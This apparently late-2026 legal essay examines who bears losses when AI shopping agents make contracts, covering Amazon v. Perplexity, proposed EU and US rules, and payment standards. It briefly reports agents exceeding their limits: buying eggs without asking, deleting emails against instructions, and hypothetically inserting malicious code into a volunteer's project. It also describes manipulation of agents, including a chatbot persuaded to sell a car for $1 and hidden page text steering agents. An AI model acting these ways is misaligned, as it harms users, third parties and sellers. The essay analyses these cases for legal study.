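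A user who overpays in this way has little chance of undoing the purchase, because the agent stayed within its limit, the price was clear, and a seller is normally free to charge more than the list price. Few of these losses will therefore reach court, even if they become common.

Sellers that agreed to a price below cost would also struggle to escape the contract, because the buyer did not know the cost and had no particular reason to suspect a mistake. A seller would have a better case if the price were absurd. Gilbert + Tobin describe a man who told a General Motors dealer's chatbot to treat every offer as binding, then persuaded it to accept $1 for a new car. Under the objective test of agreement, he could hardly claim that he thought the dealer was serious.

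All nine models are now out of date, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately used simple instructions, so current agents may do better. The budget was also stated only in those instructions. A card company could enforce it by refusing any payment above the limit, but if the agent has already accepted the seller's offer, the user may still owe the money.

### What an agent gives away about its user

An agent can also weaken its user's position without disobeying anyone. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one AI agent shop for wireless headphones in a short conversation with a seller's agent. In half of the 720 runs, the shopping agent had one of six maximum budgets between $50 and $500 and strict instructions to keep it secret. In the other half, it had no figure, only a description of the customer written to suggest one of the same six budgets, such as a consultant who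 travels often and wants reliable headphones for long flights.

A separate AI model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. When the buyer had only a description, the estimate rose by about $100 for every extra $100 the customer was supposed to be willing to spend, though it was still off by $48 on average. When the buyer had a secret budget, the estimate rose by only about $21 for every extra $100, and the average error was $92.

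The agent revealed the customer's means through how it shopped, for instance by asking about advanced features or hesitating over a $40 difference. Removing every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations made little difference to the estimates. Alavi and Nozari conclude that a user cannot solve the problem by telling the agent to be discreet, because the agent needs the description to shop well. They suggest changing the system instead, for example by adding an intermediary that hides who the customer is, although this would reduce personalisation somewhat.

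The experiment's "right" answer was the price the researchers had in mind when they wrote the description, not what a real consultant would have paid. This is an important weakness because the experiment shows that one model can recover what another was told to represent, which may be easier than guessing a stranger's budget.

If sellers can do this in practice, it might occasionally help a user in court. Suppose the seller's software works out that a student will pay about $100, and her agent then orders headphones for $500. She could argue that the seller should have known she did not expect the order. A judge would first have to decide whether an estimate inside the seller's software counts as the seller's knowledge. UNCITRAL dropped that question from its model law in 2024.

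### Malicious code in a stranger's project

An agent can also affect people who have no dealings with its user. For example, an agent asked to fix a company's booking system might slip malicious code into a free software project that the system relies on.

Contract law would not help the volunteer who maintains the project, because she has not bought or agreed to anything. Anyone harmed by the code would have to rely on tort law or a computer misuse statute, and establish whether the company that used the agent or the one that built it was at fault. The electronic commerce texts have no rule for deciding who is at fault, because they deal with contracts.

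### Amazon sues Perplexity

The first major court case about a shopping agent also depended on a computer misuse statute. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose Assistant can search Amazon's store and place orders when the user asks.

In a letter dated October 31, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had once agreed to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies settled terms, but had since stopped doing so. Amazon said it had first detected Comet's agent in the store that August, and that Perplexity had tried to hide the agent by identifying Comet as Google Chrome. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise the agent and block it.

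Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone. Perplexity replied that Amazon was really worried about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements. Amazon denied this and said Comet's assistant gave customers a worse shopping experience.

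Amazon's suit against Perplexity relied on two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute. Contract law would have been a less obvious basis for a claim. According to an analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Amazon's conditions on agents are addressed to the customers who use agents, not to the companies that make them.

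Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on March 9, 2026. According to FindLaw, she reasoned that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook through its members' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Mondaq reports that she also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

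### Why the shopper was the visitor

On August 4, 2026, nine months after Amazon sued, the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. Country News reported that the court was the first US federal appeals court to rule on whether AI agents acting for users may lawfully access an online platform. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion for a three-judge panel.

To win under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The deciding question on appeal was who had accessed Amazon's computers, and the answer depended on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the court's account of the process.

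Suppose a man asks the Assistant to find a kettle. Comet, which runs on his own computer, requests the page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges thought the clearest explanation of this was in a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, and four other organisations filed in support of Perplexity. They found that explanation consistent with what both companies had told them.

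The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read to mean a person. The Assistant could not be that person because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity is a legal person, but receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not in itself amount to accessing Amazon's computers. The person who accessed them was therefore the man who wanted a kettle, with the Assistant's help.

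This also explained why *Power Ventures* did not decide the case. Power Ventures had reached Facebook's computers itself, whereas Comet's users reached Amazon through their own machines. Perplexity had likened the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout, and Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges did not choose between these comparisons.

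The California claim failed for the same reason. Amazon had a better argument there, because that statute defines access more broadly and covers a person who causes it. Perplexity's servers determine the next step, so they arguably cause the visit. The judges nevertheless held that the user was the relevant person.

Another reason for the judges' caution was that the federal act is also a criminal statute, and courts resolve doubts about such statutes in favour of the accused. The judges were concerned that under Amazon's theory people might commit a crime merely by using an agent. They also thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 10, the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider.

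The result matches the old tool rule. In the cases from 1970 to 1989, judges treated a machine's output as the act of the business that used it, and those businesses also controlled their machines. A Comet user starts the Assistant, but Perplexity built it and keeps directing it while it shops. The Ninth Circuit could ignore this division of control because it was deciding only who had entered a computer, but a court deciding who should pay for a bad purchase would find that harder.

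The reasoning is also weaker when an agent does something its user never asked for. The man meant to visit Amazon. If his agent had broken into another company's system while shopping, he would not have accessed that system intentionally, and the agent, as a tool, could not have had legal intent. Unless the provider itself had accessed the system, the victim might have nobody to sue under the act.

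### What Amazon can still argue

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They limited the ruling to access under the federal act, to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon, and to the evidence so far. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

Because the ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, Amazon can still try to prove different facts. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's, contrary to what Perplexity had told the Ninth Circuit (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon proves this, the main reason for the decision no longer holds.

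Some agents use a browser that runs on the provider's own servers, and the ruling may not help them because the provider's computer requests the page from the shop. The provider would then look much more like the company in *Power Ventures*, even though the customer would give the same instruction and receive the same kettle. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, expected courts to examine closely what each provider does for its users, and warned of inconsistent results and high legal costs.

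The judges also said in a footnote that their decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Goldman asked whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users, since the court had found that the users were the ones visiting the site. Suing shoppers would be bad for business, and Amazon has easier ways to enforce its terms. On September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent breached conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

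Amazon told reporters that Meta's assistant, Muse, did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods. Amazon compared AI agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

A contract claim against Perplexity itself would be harder. In *Register.com v. Verio*, the court held that a company that knew a website's terms accepted them each time it returned for more data. Perplexity knew Amazon's terms after the letter of October 31. But if its customers are the ones who visit Amazon, Perplexity can answer that it never visited the site itself and so never accepted the terms. Amazon might do better by arguing that Perplexity knowingly encouraged customers to break their contracts with Amazon, which can be a tort.

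### Whether the purchase binds the user

The court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* did not consider whether an agent's order binds the person who sent it, because nobody in the case was trying to get out of a purchase. It noted "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for AI agents. Its reasoning suggests that the user is responsible, since a person who visits a shop with a tool presumably also buys with it. But the judges were interpreting one word in a hacking statute, so a later court could accept all of their reasoning and still release a user from a purchase if her agent had spent ten times her limit.

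Legal scholars disagree about how the law should treat contracts made by AI programs. Gilbert + Tobin describe a theory by Oliver, who argues that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts offers to accept whatever terms it negotiates. On this view, the user is bound even if the program ignores her budget. Lauren Scholz, a legal academic, thinks that vague instructions cannot show enough intention to support a promise. She would treat the program as a "constructive agent", applying parts of agency law without making it a legal person, much as Kerr proposed in 1999.

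Oliver objects to the agency approach mainly because a court that treats a program as an agent may have to find out what the program believed or intended, for example when one side pleads mistake, and that would be slow and expensive. His own theory avoids the problem by giving the user almost no way to get out of the contract. The theory also assumes that the shop knows it is dealing with a program, since an offer depends on what the other side can see.

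That assumption may often be wrong, which makes Amazon's complaint about disguise relevant here too. If Comet looks like an ordinary browser, Amazon sees an ordinary customer placing an order, and the objective test binds her without any new theory. She would also find it harder to plead mistake, because Amazon had no reason to think software had chosen the goods. An agent that identifies itself risks being blocked, as Muse was, but gives its user a better argument that the shop should have questioned a strange order.

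A user who loses against the shop may turn to the company that supplied the agent. The Ninth Circuit left open whether that company is liable, and Bristows, a law firm, warns that customers may have very little recourse against suppliers under their contracts if an agent goes wrong.

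## Legislators and private bodies begin to write specific rules (2025 to 2026)

A customer whose AI agent overspends may want her money back from the company that supplied the agent. The UN and US texts on electronic commerce left the relationship between customer and supplier to other law, and the European Law Institute's rules on it are not binding. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed binding rules on shopping agents as part of the Digital Fairness Act, a broad reform of EU consumer law.

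### What a consumer lets her agent do

The European Commission had first reviewed three existing consumer directives. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that their general principles had given businesses enough certainty but had left gaps. The Commission wants to replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that would apply directly in all 27 member states. Most of the new rules concern matters such as manipulative web design, influencers and subscription traps, but Articles 26 and 27 deal with programs that make contracts.

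Under article 3, an "automated system" is software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as entering into a contract, without needing a person to step in. The law firm William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026) explains that this includes AI systems that people supervise. The definition does not depend on the one in the EU's AI Act. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports lawyers' view that it may therefore also cover simple tools that follow fixed rules, such as a printer that orders its own ink. Under this definition, as under the UN's 2024 one, judges do not have to decide whether an autonomous program qualifies.

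Article 26 would apply to any business that offers such a system to consumers, whether it is a shop with its own assistant or a company whose agent buys from many shops. When she first used the agent, a consumer would have to choose whether it should ask her to confirm every contract, only certain contracts, or none. If she chose to confirm only certain contracts, she would set the criteria, such as a maximum price. She could change her choice at any time, and the provider would have to send her a record of it in a form she could keep. Before asking her to approve a purchase, the agent would have to tell her basic facts, including the price and who was selling. The article does not cover financial services.

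These rules would supply a clear grant of authority, which agency law takes for granted and the electronic commerce statutes never required. Kerr proposed in 1999 that a program should bind its user only within its actual or apparent authority, which assumes that somebody has set limits. People who tell an AI agent to find a good deal on towels often haven't set any. Article 26 would make the provider ask at least about price and whether the user wants to see each purchase before it is made, but it would not settle what counts as a good deal.

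Suppose a woman tells her agent to ask before spending more than €60, and it spends €600 on towels without asking. The provider has probably breached article 26. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that a breach of any of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, for which the remedies under current EU law include compensation. The record of her setting would be good evidence, and she would not have to show what anyone at the shop knew.

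The validity of her contract with the shop is a separate question, which national contract law would probably still decide. Unless the shop supplied the agent, it has not breached article 26, and it may never have seen her limit.

For many purchases she would not need to win that argument, because EU law already lets consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The recitals, the explanatory statements that precede the articles, confirm that a consumer who uses an agent keeps her rights even if she has turned confirmation off. She could return the towels, though she might have to pay the postage. The right to cancel does not cover a hotel room or a concert ticket for a fixed date, so disputes over agents' mistakes are more likely to concern travel and events than goods like towels.

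Confirmation also has a drawback for the consumer. If the agent had shown her the €600 price and she had approved it without looking, she would have little basis for a complaint. Confirmation screens have the same effect under section 10(2) of UETA. A provider that wants to avoid claims could encourage customers to confirm everything, and someone who gets ten requests a day will soon stop reading them.

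### Agents that earn money from the seller

A human agent owes her principal a duty of loyalty. If a buyer's agent takes a commission from the seller without the buyer's informed consent, the buyer can usually undo the deal or claim the commission. A computer program is not a legal agent, so it owes no such duty, and the electronic commerce statutes did not impose one on the company behind it.

Article 26(4)(b) would come close to doing so. If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has any other conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting she chose. Suppose one shop sells suitable towels for €50 and another sells them for €55 but pays the agent's provider a commission. The agent could buy from the first shop on its own, but would have to disclose the commission and ask before buying from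 the second. The lawyers writing for Legal 500 conclude that autonomy would become "the privilege of the unconflicted". A provider that wanted its agent to shop unattended would have to earn its money from something other than commissions, such as subscriptions.

That would put real pressure on providers' business models. But while the consumer would learn that there was a reason for the agent to propose the €55 towels, she would not necessarily learn that it had found the same towels for €50 and left them out. To prevent that, a law would have to regulate how agents choose what to propose, which is much harder to check than whether they asked a question.

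The rule is also unclear about a shop's own assistant. Such an assistant exists to sell the shop's goods, so the shop arguably has a conflict of interest in every sale. On a strict reading, the assistant could never buy anything without confirmation, and the third setting would be useless to its customers. On a looser reading, the shop could steer customers towards its most profitable products without telling them, because everybody knows whose assistant it is. The recitals give sponsored suggestions as an example of a conflict, so the Commission was probably thinking mainly of hidden payments.

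### When both sides use programs

Article 27 would reduce the information a seller must provide when both the buyer and the seller use programs. EU law currently requires an online shop to display the main features of the goods and the total price prominently, just before the customer orders. This requirement makes little sense if the customer's agent orders through a direct connection, with no page to look at.

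South Africa's 2002 rule takes the opposite approach to the Commission's by protecting a party from terms that no person could have reviewed. The Commission's approach makes automated trade easier, but it relies heavily on the consumer's agent to pass on important information. A consumer who has turned off confirmation might find out what she has bought only after the sale.

Web pages could also mislead the agent. Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would apply to every trader, whereas the EU's existing rule covers only online platforms. If a shop hides text in a page to persuade AI agents to pick its most expensive towels, it deceives the agent and harms the person the agent is shopping for. A court could reasonably treat that as manipulating a consumer, but the drafters clearly had people viewing the page in mind.

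### Supporters and critics of the European proposal

In *Digitalregeln* (2026), Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues gave the Science Media Center Germany their first assessments two days after the Commission published its text. Christoph Busch, a law professor in Osnabrück, welcomed the rules on shopping agents because they would keep consumers in control of automated purchases, which neither the AI Act nor the EU's law on online platforms regulates. He wants to prevent AI agents from becoming "double agents". Busch has a stake in the proposal because, according to Dolejš, the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work on AI agents. Dolejš adds that Busch considers the rules on shopping agents the most innovative part of the proposal.

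Others had asked for such rules before the proposal appeared. In March, the *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) from BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, called on the EU to clarify the law on AI contracting. *The Digital Fairness Act and the future of EU consumer law*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, described purchases by AI agents as the "blind spot" of the political debate, but warned against adding another layer of regulation where there was no clear gap.

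Businesses were less enthusiastic. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, had argued a year earlier that existing EU laws already guaranteed transparency and human oversight where companies used automation. That is only partly true of shopping agents. EU data protection law, for example, restricts companies' fully automated decisions about people, but that restriction does not cover a shopper whose own program buys the wrong towels. EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) includes a response from three retail associations, which asked legislators to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps and to spare honest businesses new burdens. By that standard, article 26 is easier to defend than much of the rest of the act.

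In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) questioned the scope and coherence of the whole text. They left AI agents for later study, along with technology neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour or require a particular technology. The broad definition of an automated system helps keep the law neutral because it covers both old and new software. But it could also oblige the maker of the ink-ordering printer to offer three levels of autonomy for a product that only buys ink.

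The act would let the Commission itself investigate companies in some large cross-border cases and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the new rules and stronger enforcement could together save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year. That figure covers everything from concert tickets to subscriptions, so it doesn't show how much of the saving would come from the rules on agents.

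In December 2026 the act was still a proposal. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had taken a position, and either could change articles 26 and 27. The rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls short for a law that requires so many websites to change. The Science Media Center cites a timetable under which the act would be fully binding by 2030. Companies will therefore probably design several more generations of shopping agents before anyone can enforce it.

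### Loyalty and blame in the United States

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft bill on AI agents in June 2026. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, he wants a federal registry of trusted agents and wants agents to operate like fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must put another person's interests before their own. Warner argued that agents "must be accountable to the people they serve".

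The registry would help shops tell whether an agent is reputable, a question that Amazon's dispute with Perplexity raised. Karnow's "Turing Registry" would also have collected premiums to pay for harm. Without such a fund, a shop would know whom it was dealing with, but it would remain unsettled who paid when a registered agent went wrong. The registry could also favour large providers if shops began to refuse all unregistered agents.

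The bill's full title is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act. The words "access" and "nondiscriminatory" suggest that Warner is also thinking of large platforms that shut out other companies' agents. Amazon, which has blocked such agents, would probably object. The UN's principle of non-discrimination never required anyone to deal with a machine.

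Fiduciary duties would go further than the Commission's rule on conflicts. An agent that skipped the €50 towels in favour of the €55 ones might breach a duty of loyalty even if it disclosed its commission. But loyalty is a general standard, so Warner's approach would leave much more to judges, who would have to decide case by case whether, for example, a shopping agent must search every shop and whether it may prefer one that delivers faster. The Commission's rule is narrower and easier to apply, since a regulator can check whether the agent disclosed the payment and asked.

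Warner released the text as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment, and it is not law. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the current session ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

California already has a much shorter law, Assembly Bill 316, which passed in 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

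Under the California law, a program's autonomy alone is not a defense. That settles, at least in California, one of the questions about autonomous programs that UETA's drafters left to the courts. The law may change few results, since the tribunal in Moffatt's case rejected a similar argument without such a law, but it spares claimants from having to answer the argument.

The law does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame another party. Suppose the volunteer whose software project received an AI agent's malicious code sues both the company that used the agent and the one that built it. Neither company can argue that the agent did it by itself, but each can blame the other, and she still has to prove her case under ordinary tort law. The law also doesn't amend California's version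 of UETA, so whether an agent's order binds its user still depends on that older statute and the law of mistake.

### Trials in Delaware and Russia

Officials in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have revived the idea of making programs legal persons. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a proposed kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company, in which an AI agent would manage daily business. These companies would operate in a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which regulators closely supervise a few participants under special rules. Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal work, is leading the project with the office of Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez.

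She and John Nay, Norm Ai's founder, argued in *Fortune* in July that AI systems were becoming able to negotiate contracts and pay suppliers without constant human direction. They wanted policymakers to bring this activity into an established legal framework rather than try to prohibit it. "The answer is to wrap AI in legal form," they wrote. Nay has an obvious interest in this answer because his company could profit from a new market in supervised AI businesses.

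The proposal meets some of the practical objections that Allen and Widdison raised in 1996. The legal person would be the company, which has a name, appears in a public register and can own money.

But a company normally pays its debts only from its own assets. If an Artificial Intelligence Company with $5,000 in the bank orders $300,000 of printer cartridges, the supplier may recover very little, even if the contract is clearly valid. When an accounting firm's agent places the same order, the supplier can at least pursue the firm. The amount of capital or insurance that Delaware requires would therefore matter more to suppliers than the AI's legal status. A sandbox is a sensible way to find out how much is enough, provided that the companies' trading partners know they are dealing with Artificial Intelligence Companies. The proposal would not help a woman whose agent buys towels for her,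 because that agent acts for a person and does not run a business.

Delaware had only proposed the new company when PYMNTS reported on it in July 2026, and Russia's plan is at an earlier stage. On November 27, Kommersant's *Минэкономразвития предложило определить правила заключения сделок ИИ-агентами* (2026) reported that the economic development ministry had included AI agents in a draft national strategy on digital platforms. Users could delegate tasks to an agent, such as finding and buying goods on an online marketplace. The government would write rules for identifying the agent, its operator and the person it acts for, and for dividing responsibility for any harm between them. It would test these rules in an experimental legal regime before writing them into ordinary legislation.

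Those are the right questions, and the 2005 UN treaty, to which Russia is a party, does not answer them. The draft strategy does not answer them yet either, and only directs the government to do so.

A trial lets officials correct a bad rule before it applies to everyone, an advantage the drafters of 1999 did not have. But the companies that take part may shape the results. Yandex, a Russian technology group, is helping to write the strategy. According to the newspaper *Vedomosti*, Yandex and Sber stand to gain the most from it because they own both AI models and marketplaces. A rule that works when one company runs both the agent and the shop may work badly for an independent agent that buys from unrelated sellers.

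### Private records of what the agent agreed to

Private bodies have moved faster than legislators. In September 2026, PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* reported on an open standard from the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that runs private dispute hearings. The standard records the terms a seller offered and the terms the agent accepted. It also holds unusually expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

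The idea behind it is that setting a budget does not authorize everything an agent does within it. Someone who asks an agent for a holiday under $3,000 has not necessarily agreed to a hotel booking that can't be canceled. A court would have trouble deciding what the person did agree to without a record of which choices they approved and which the agent made alone. In the Internet Archive's dispute with Suzanne Shell, the parties argued over whether a crawler had accepted terms. A log like this would at least show what the terms were and what the program did with them.

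A log does not determine whether the terms bind the customer. Target, the American retailer, already treats an agent's choices as the customer's own, and a complete log might only prove that the agent accepted a condition the customer would have refused. The log helps him most if it shows that the agent should have stopped to ask and didn't. Sellers benefit too, because a customer will find it harder to deny a purchase the log shows he approved. The American Arbitration Association has its own reason to promote the standard, since it earns fees from hearing disputes.

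Payment companies have concentrated on proving that the customer authorised the payment. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. A customer who is present when the agent shops approves the final basket with a digital signature, which shows that she approved it and that nobody has altered it since. If she wants the agent to buy later without her, she signs conditions in advance, such as a price limit and a deadline. In the same month, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released a standard that lets an agent pay with a token instead of a card number. The token works only for a particular seller and up to a set amount. Visa followed in October with a method for agents to identify themselves, so that shops can tell approved agents from unknown bots.

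These standards address several points that the electronic commerce statutes left open. A signed limit is strong evidence of what the user authorised. A token that fails above $60 prevents the overspending, which is better than resolving a dispute about it later. Identifying agents addresses Amazon's complaint about disguised ones.

A signed limit could also change what the seller knows. If the seller receives the woman's conditions with the order and her agent then exceeds them, the seller can hardly deny that it had reason to suspect a mistake. She would have a good case for unilateral mistake, or for relief under article 8 of the UN's 2024 model law in a country that has enacted it. But a seller that sees a limit of $60 before quoting a price has little reason to ask for $45. Zhu and colleagues' AI buyers lost money this way when they revealed their budgets. The best time to share the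 limit is therefore after the two sides agree on a price.

### Who is outside the private rules

The trading partner agreements of the 1980s and 1990s served a similar purpose, but they bound only the companies that signed them. A shop and an agent with no previous dealings can use the same payment standard if both have adopted it.

The shopper has less influence than a trading partner, which could try to negotiate changes or refuse to sign. A consumer who uses an AI agent accepts the terms of the agent provider, the card company and the shop, and cannot negotiate any of them. Article 26 would give her some protection in the EU by requiring the provider to offer the three settings regardless of its own terms. Most American shoppers have only the private rules and whatever disputes their card company allows. PYMNTS reports that 23% of American consumers trust AI to handle payments.

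Payment standards also don't cover contracts that begin without a payment. The accounting firm's agent that ordered 5,000 cartridges could have bought them on credit, with an invoice due in 30 days, and no card company would have checked the order before the supplier accepted it. An agent that signs up for a free trial may accept an arbitration clause or a subscription that starts charging later. The Legal Context Protocol could record those terms, but only if the seller and the agent's provider both use it.

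Small shops and independent developers may be left out because each standard takes work to install. A developer who cannot get approval from the card companies may also find that shops treat its agent as an intruder. The standards do even less for the volunteer with malicious code in her project, who has neither bought nor signed anything, and no payment limit would have protected her. Of all these measures, only California's law clearly applies to a case like hers, and it removes one defence without deciding who should pay.

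## Will deferral followed by adjudication work for AI agents?

Deferral leaves the consequences of machine-made contracts to existing law, and adjudication then lets judges make the rules case by case. This approach works if people can predict how a dispute will end, if losses fall on those who could have prevented them or can afford them, and if the rules are in place before the technology changes.

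By this standard, deferral followed by adjudication worked well for website terms but less well for visiting bots and pricing errors. Its successes also came under conditions that AI agents may not share.

### What helped in the past

In the early cases, a person had decided beforehand what the machine would do. The London garage had fixed its charges, and B2C2's director had typed in the price at which his software sold ether. AI agents choose their own steps. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) expects some of their actions to be "highly unpredictable or unintuitive".

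This matters less for assigning responsibility than for the law of mistake. A company that often uses an agent can estimate roughly how many of the agent's orders will go wrong and set money aside, which is enough to justify holding the company responsible for the orders. But the law of mistake often depends on what somebody knew, or should have known, about one particular order, and an overall error rate is not enough to establish that.

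Claimants in the past also knew whom to sue, and the defendant could usually pay. This is still true of most shopping agents, because the shop has the customer's name, address and card number, but that may change. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on how the law has dealt with non-human legal persons for two thousand years, from the Roman *universitas*, an early kind of corporation, to Hindu idols and rivers. Each had human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. Rajagopalan points out that some AI agents have no identifiable human in that position.

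Kolt adds that an agent may create other agents or pass work to them. If a woman's travel agent program passes a hotel search to another company's program, and that program books a room in the wrong city, the hotel may not be able to tell whose booking it was.

Many consumers' losses were small and easy to reverse. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention a journalist whose OpenAI agent, Operator, bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking. The journalist got an alert from the card company and could have disputed the charge. An agent with access to more than a card can cause worse losses, including ones a card company can't reverse. Desai and Riedl also cite a security researcher at Meta whose agent ignored her instructions and deleted emails.

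They argue that online commerce already has good defences against an agent's mistakes. In their example, a historian asks an agent to buy anything on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent tries to buy a rare book whose cheapest copy costs $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been pushing each other's prices up, as happened to a book about flies in 2011. The card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit. For a smaller mistake, she could ask for a chargeback, in which the card company reverses the payment, or claim under a platform's guarantee, such as one of Amazon's that covers up to $2,500.

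But a credit limit stops only purchases that exceed it. If the historian's limit were $10,000, the agent could spend $9,000 on a book she would have bought for $90. A chargeback gets her money back without deciding whether she owed it, so the seller could still sue.

Some of these defences came from Congress, which had capped consumers' losses from stolen cards and given cardholders a right to dispute some purchases. Judges could take their time over online contracts partly because Congress had already legislated on payments. Consumers who use AI agents have weaker protection, since the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 probably leaves them with the loss when their own agent overspends.

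Private remedies also keep disputes away from judges. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur who used AI to sell products and handle customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them. This was probably good business, but it produced no precedent. Appeals happen only when someone thinks a dispute is worth the trouble. *Quoine* was appealed because thousands of bitcoin were at stake, but few people would appeal over a purchase as small as a dozen eggs. The small losses and private remedies that make deferral tolerable also slow adjudication down.

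Even a large case may not settle the most important question, which is what software providers owe to others. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court allowed discrimination claims against a company whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers who used it. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) treats the case as a preview of how software providers could become directly liable. The case dates from 2023, and Workday was still seeking permission to appeal in March 2026, according to a motion cited in *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026). One of its arguments concerned whether the federal age discrimination statute covers such claims by job applicants. An appeals court could decide that point without considering what providers owe.

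### How long the courts took

The delay looks very different depending on where one starts counting.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| UN Model Law on Electronic Commerce, June 1996 | *Quoine* appeal, February 2020 | Nearly 24 years |
| UETA and its comment on autonomous programs, July 1999 | *Amazon v. Perplexity* appeal, August 2026 | 27 years |
| Quoine's disputed trades, April 2017 | *Quoine* appeal, February 2020 | 2 years 10 months |
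| Release of OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 | *Amazon v. Perplexity* appeal, August 2026 | 1 year 6 months |
| Amazon's lawsuit, November 2025 | *Amazon v. Perplexity* appeal, August 2026 | 9 months |

The two longest delays make the courts look slower than they were. There were no AI shopping agents in 1999, so nobody could have sued over one. Once such agents were on sale, an appeals court ruled on one within about a year and a half.

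But that ruling was about who had entered a website under a hacking statute. *Quoine* is a better guide to how long a dispute over a bad purchase might take. If Operator had made such a purchase on the day OpenAI released it, and the case had moved as fast as *Quoine*, the appeal ruling would come in November 2027.

AI agents have changed a great deal in less time than that. In late 2024 Anthropic had just released an agent that could use a computer. By May 2026, according to a company statement that Desai and Riedl cite, its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it added to its own software. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own computer and can change or delete files there, had 2 million weekly users by February 2026. A judge who ruled on Operator in late 2027 would be weighing evidence about a product that had probably been obsolete for years.

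Slow courts are a smaller problem when judges base their rules on what the parties could see, because a late rule can still be useful if it doesn't depend on how the program works. The objective test of agreement has remained in use through ticket machines, websites and chatbots. The *Quoine* majority's rule, by contrast, depends on a programmer having decided the output in advance, and within two years lawyers were questioning whether it suited newer systems.

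### Whether existing law is enough

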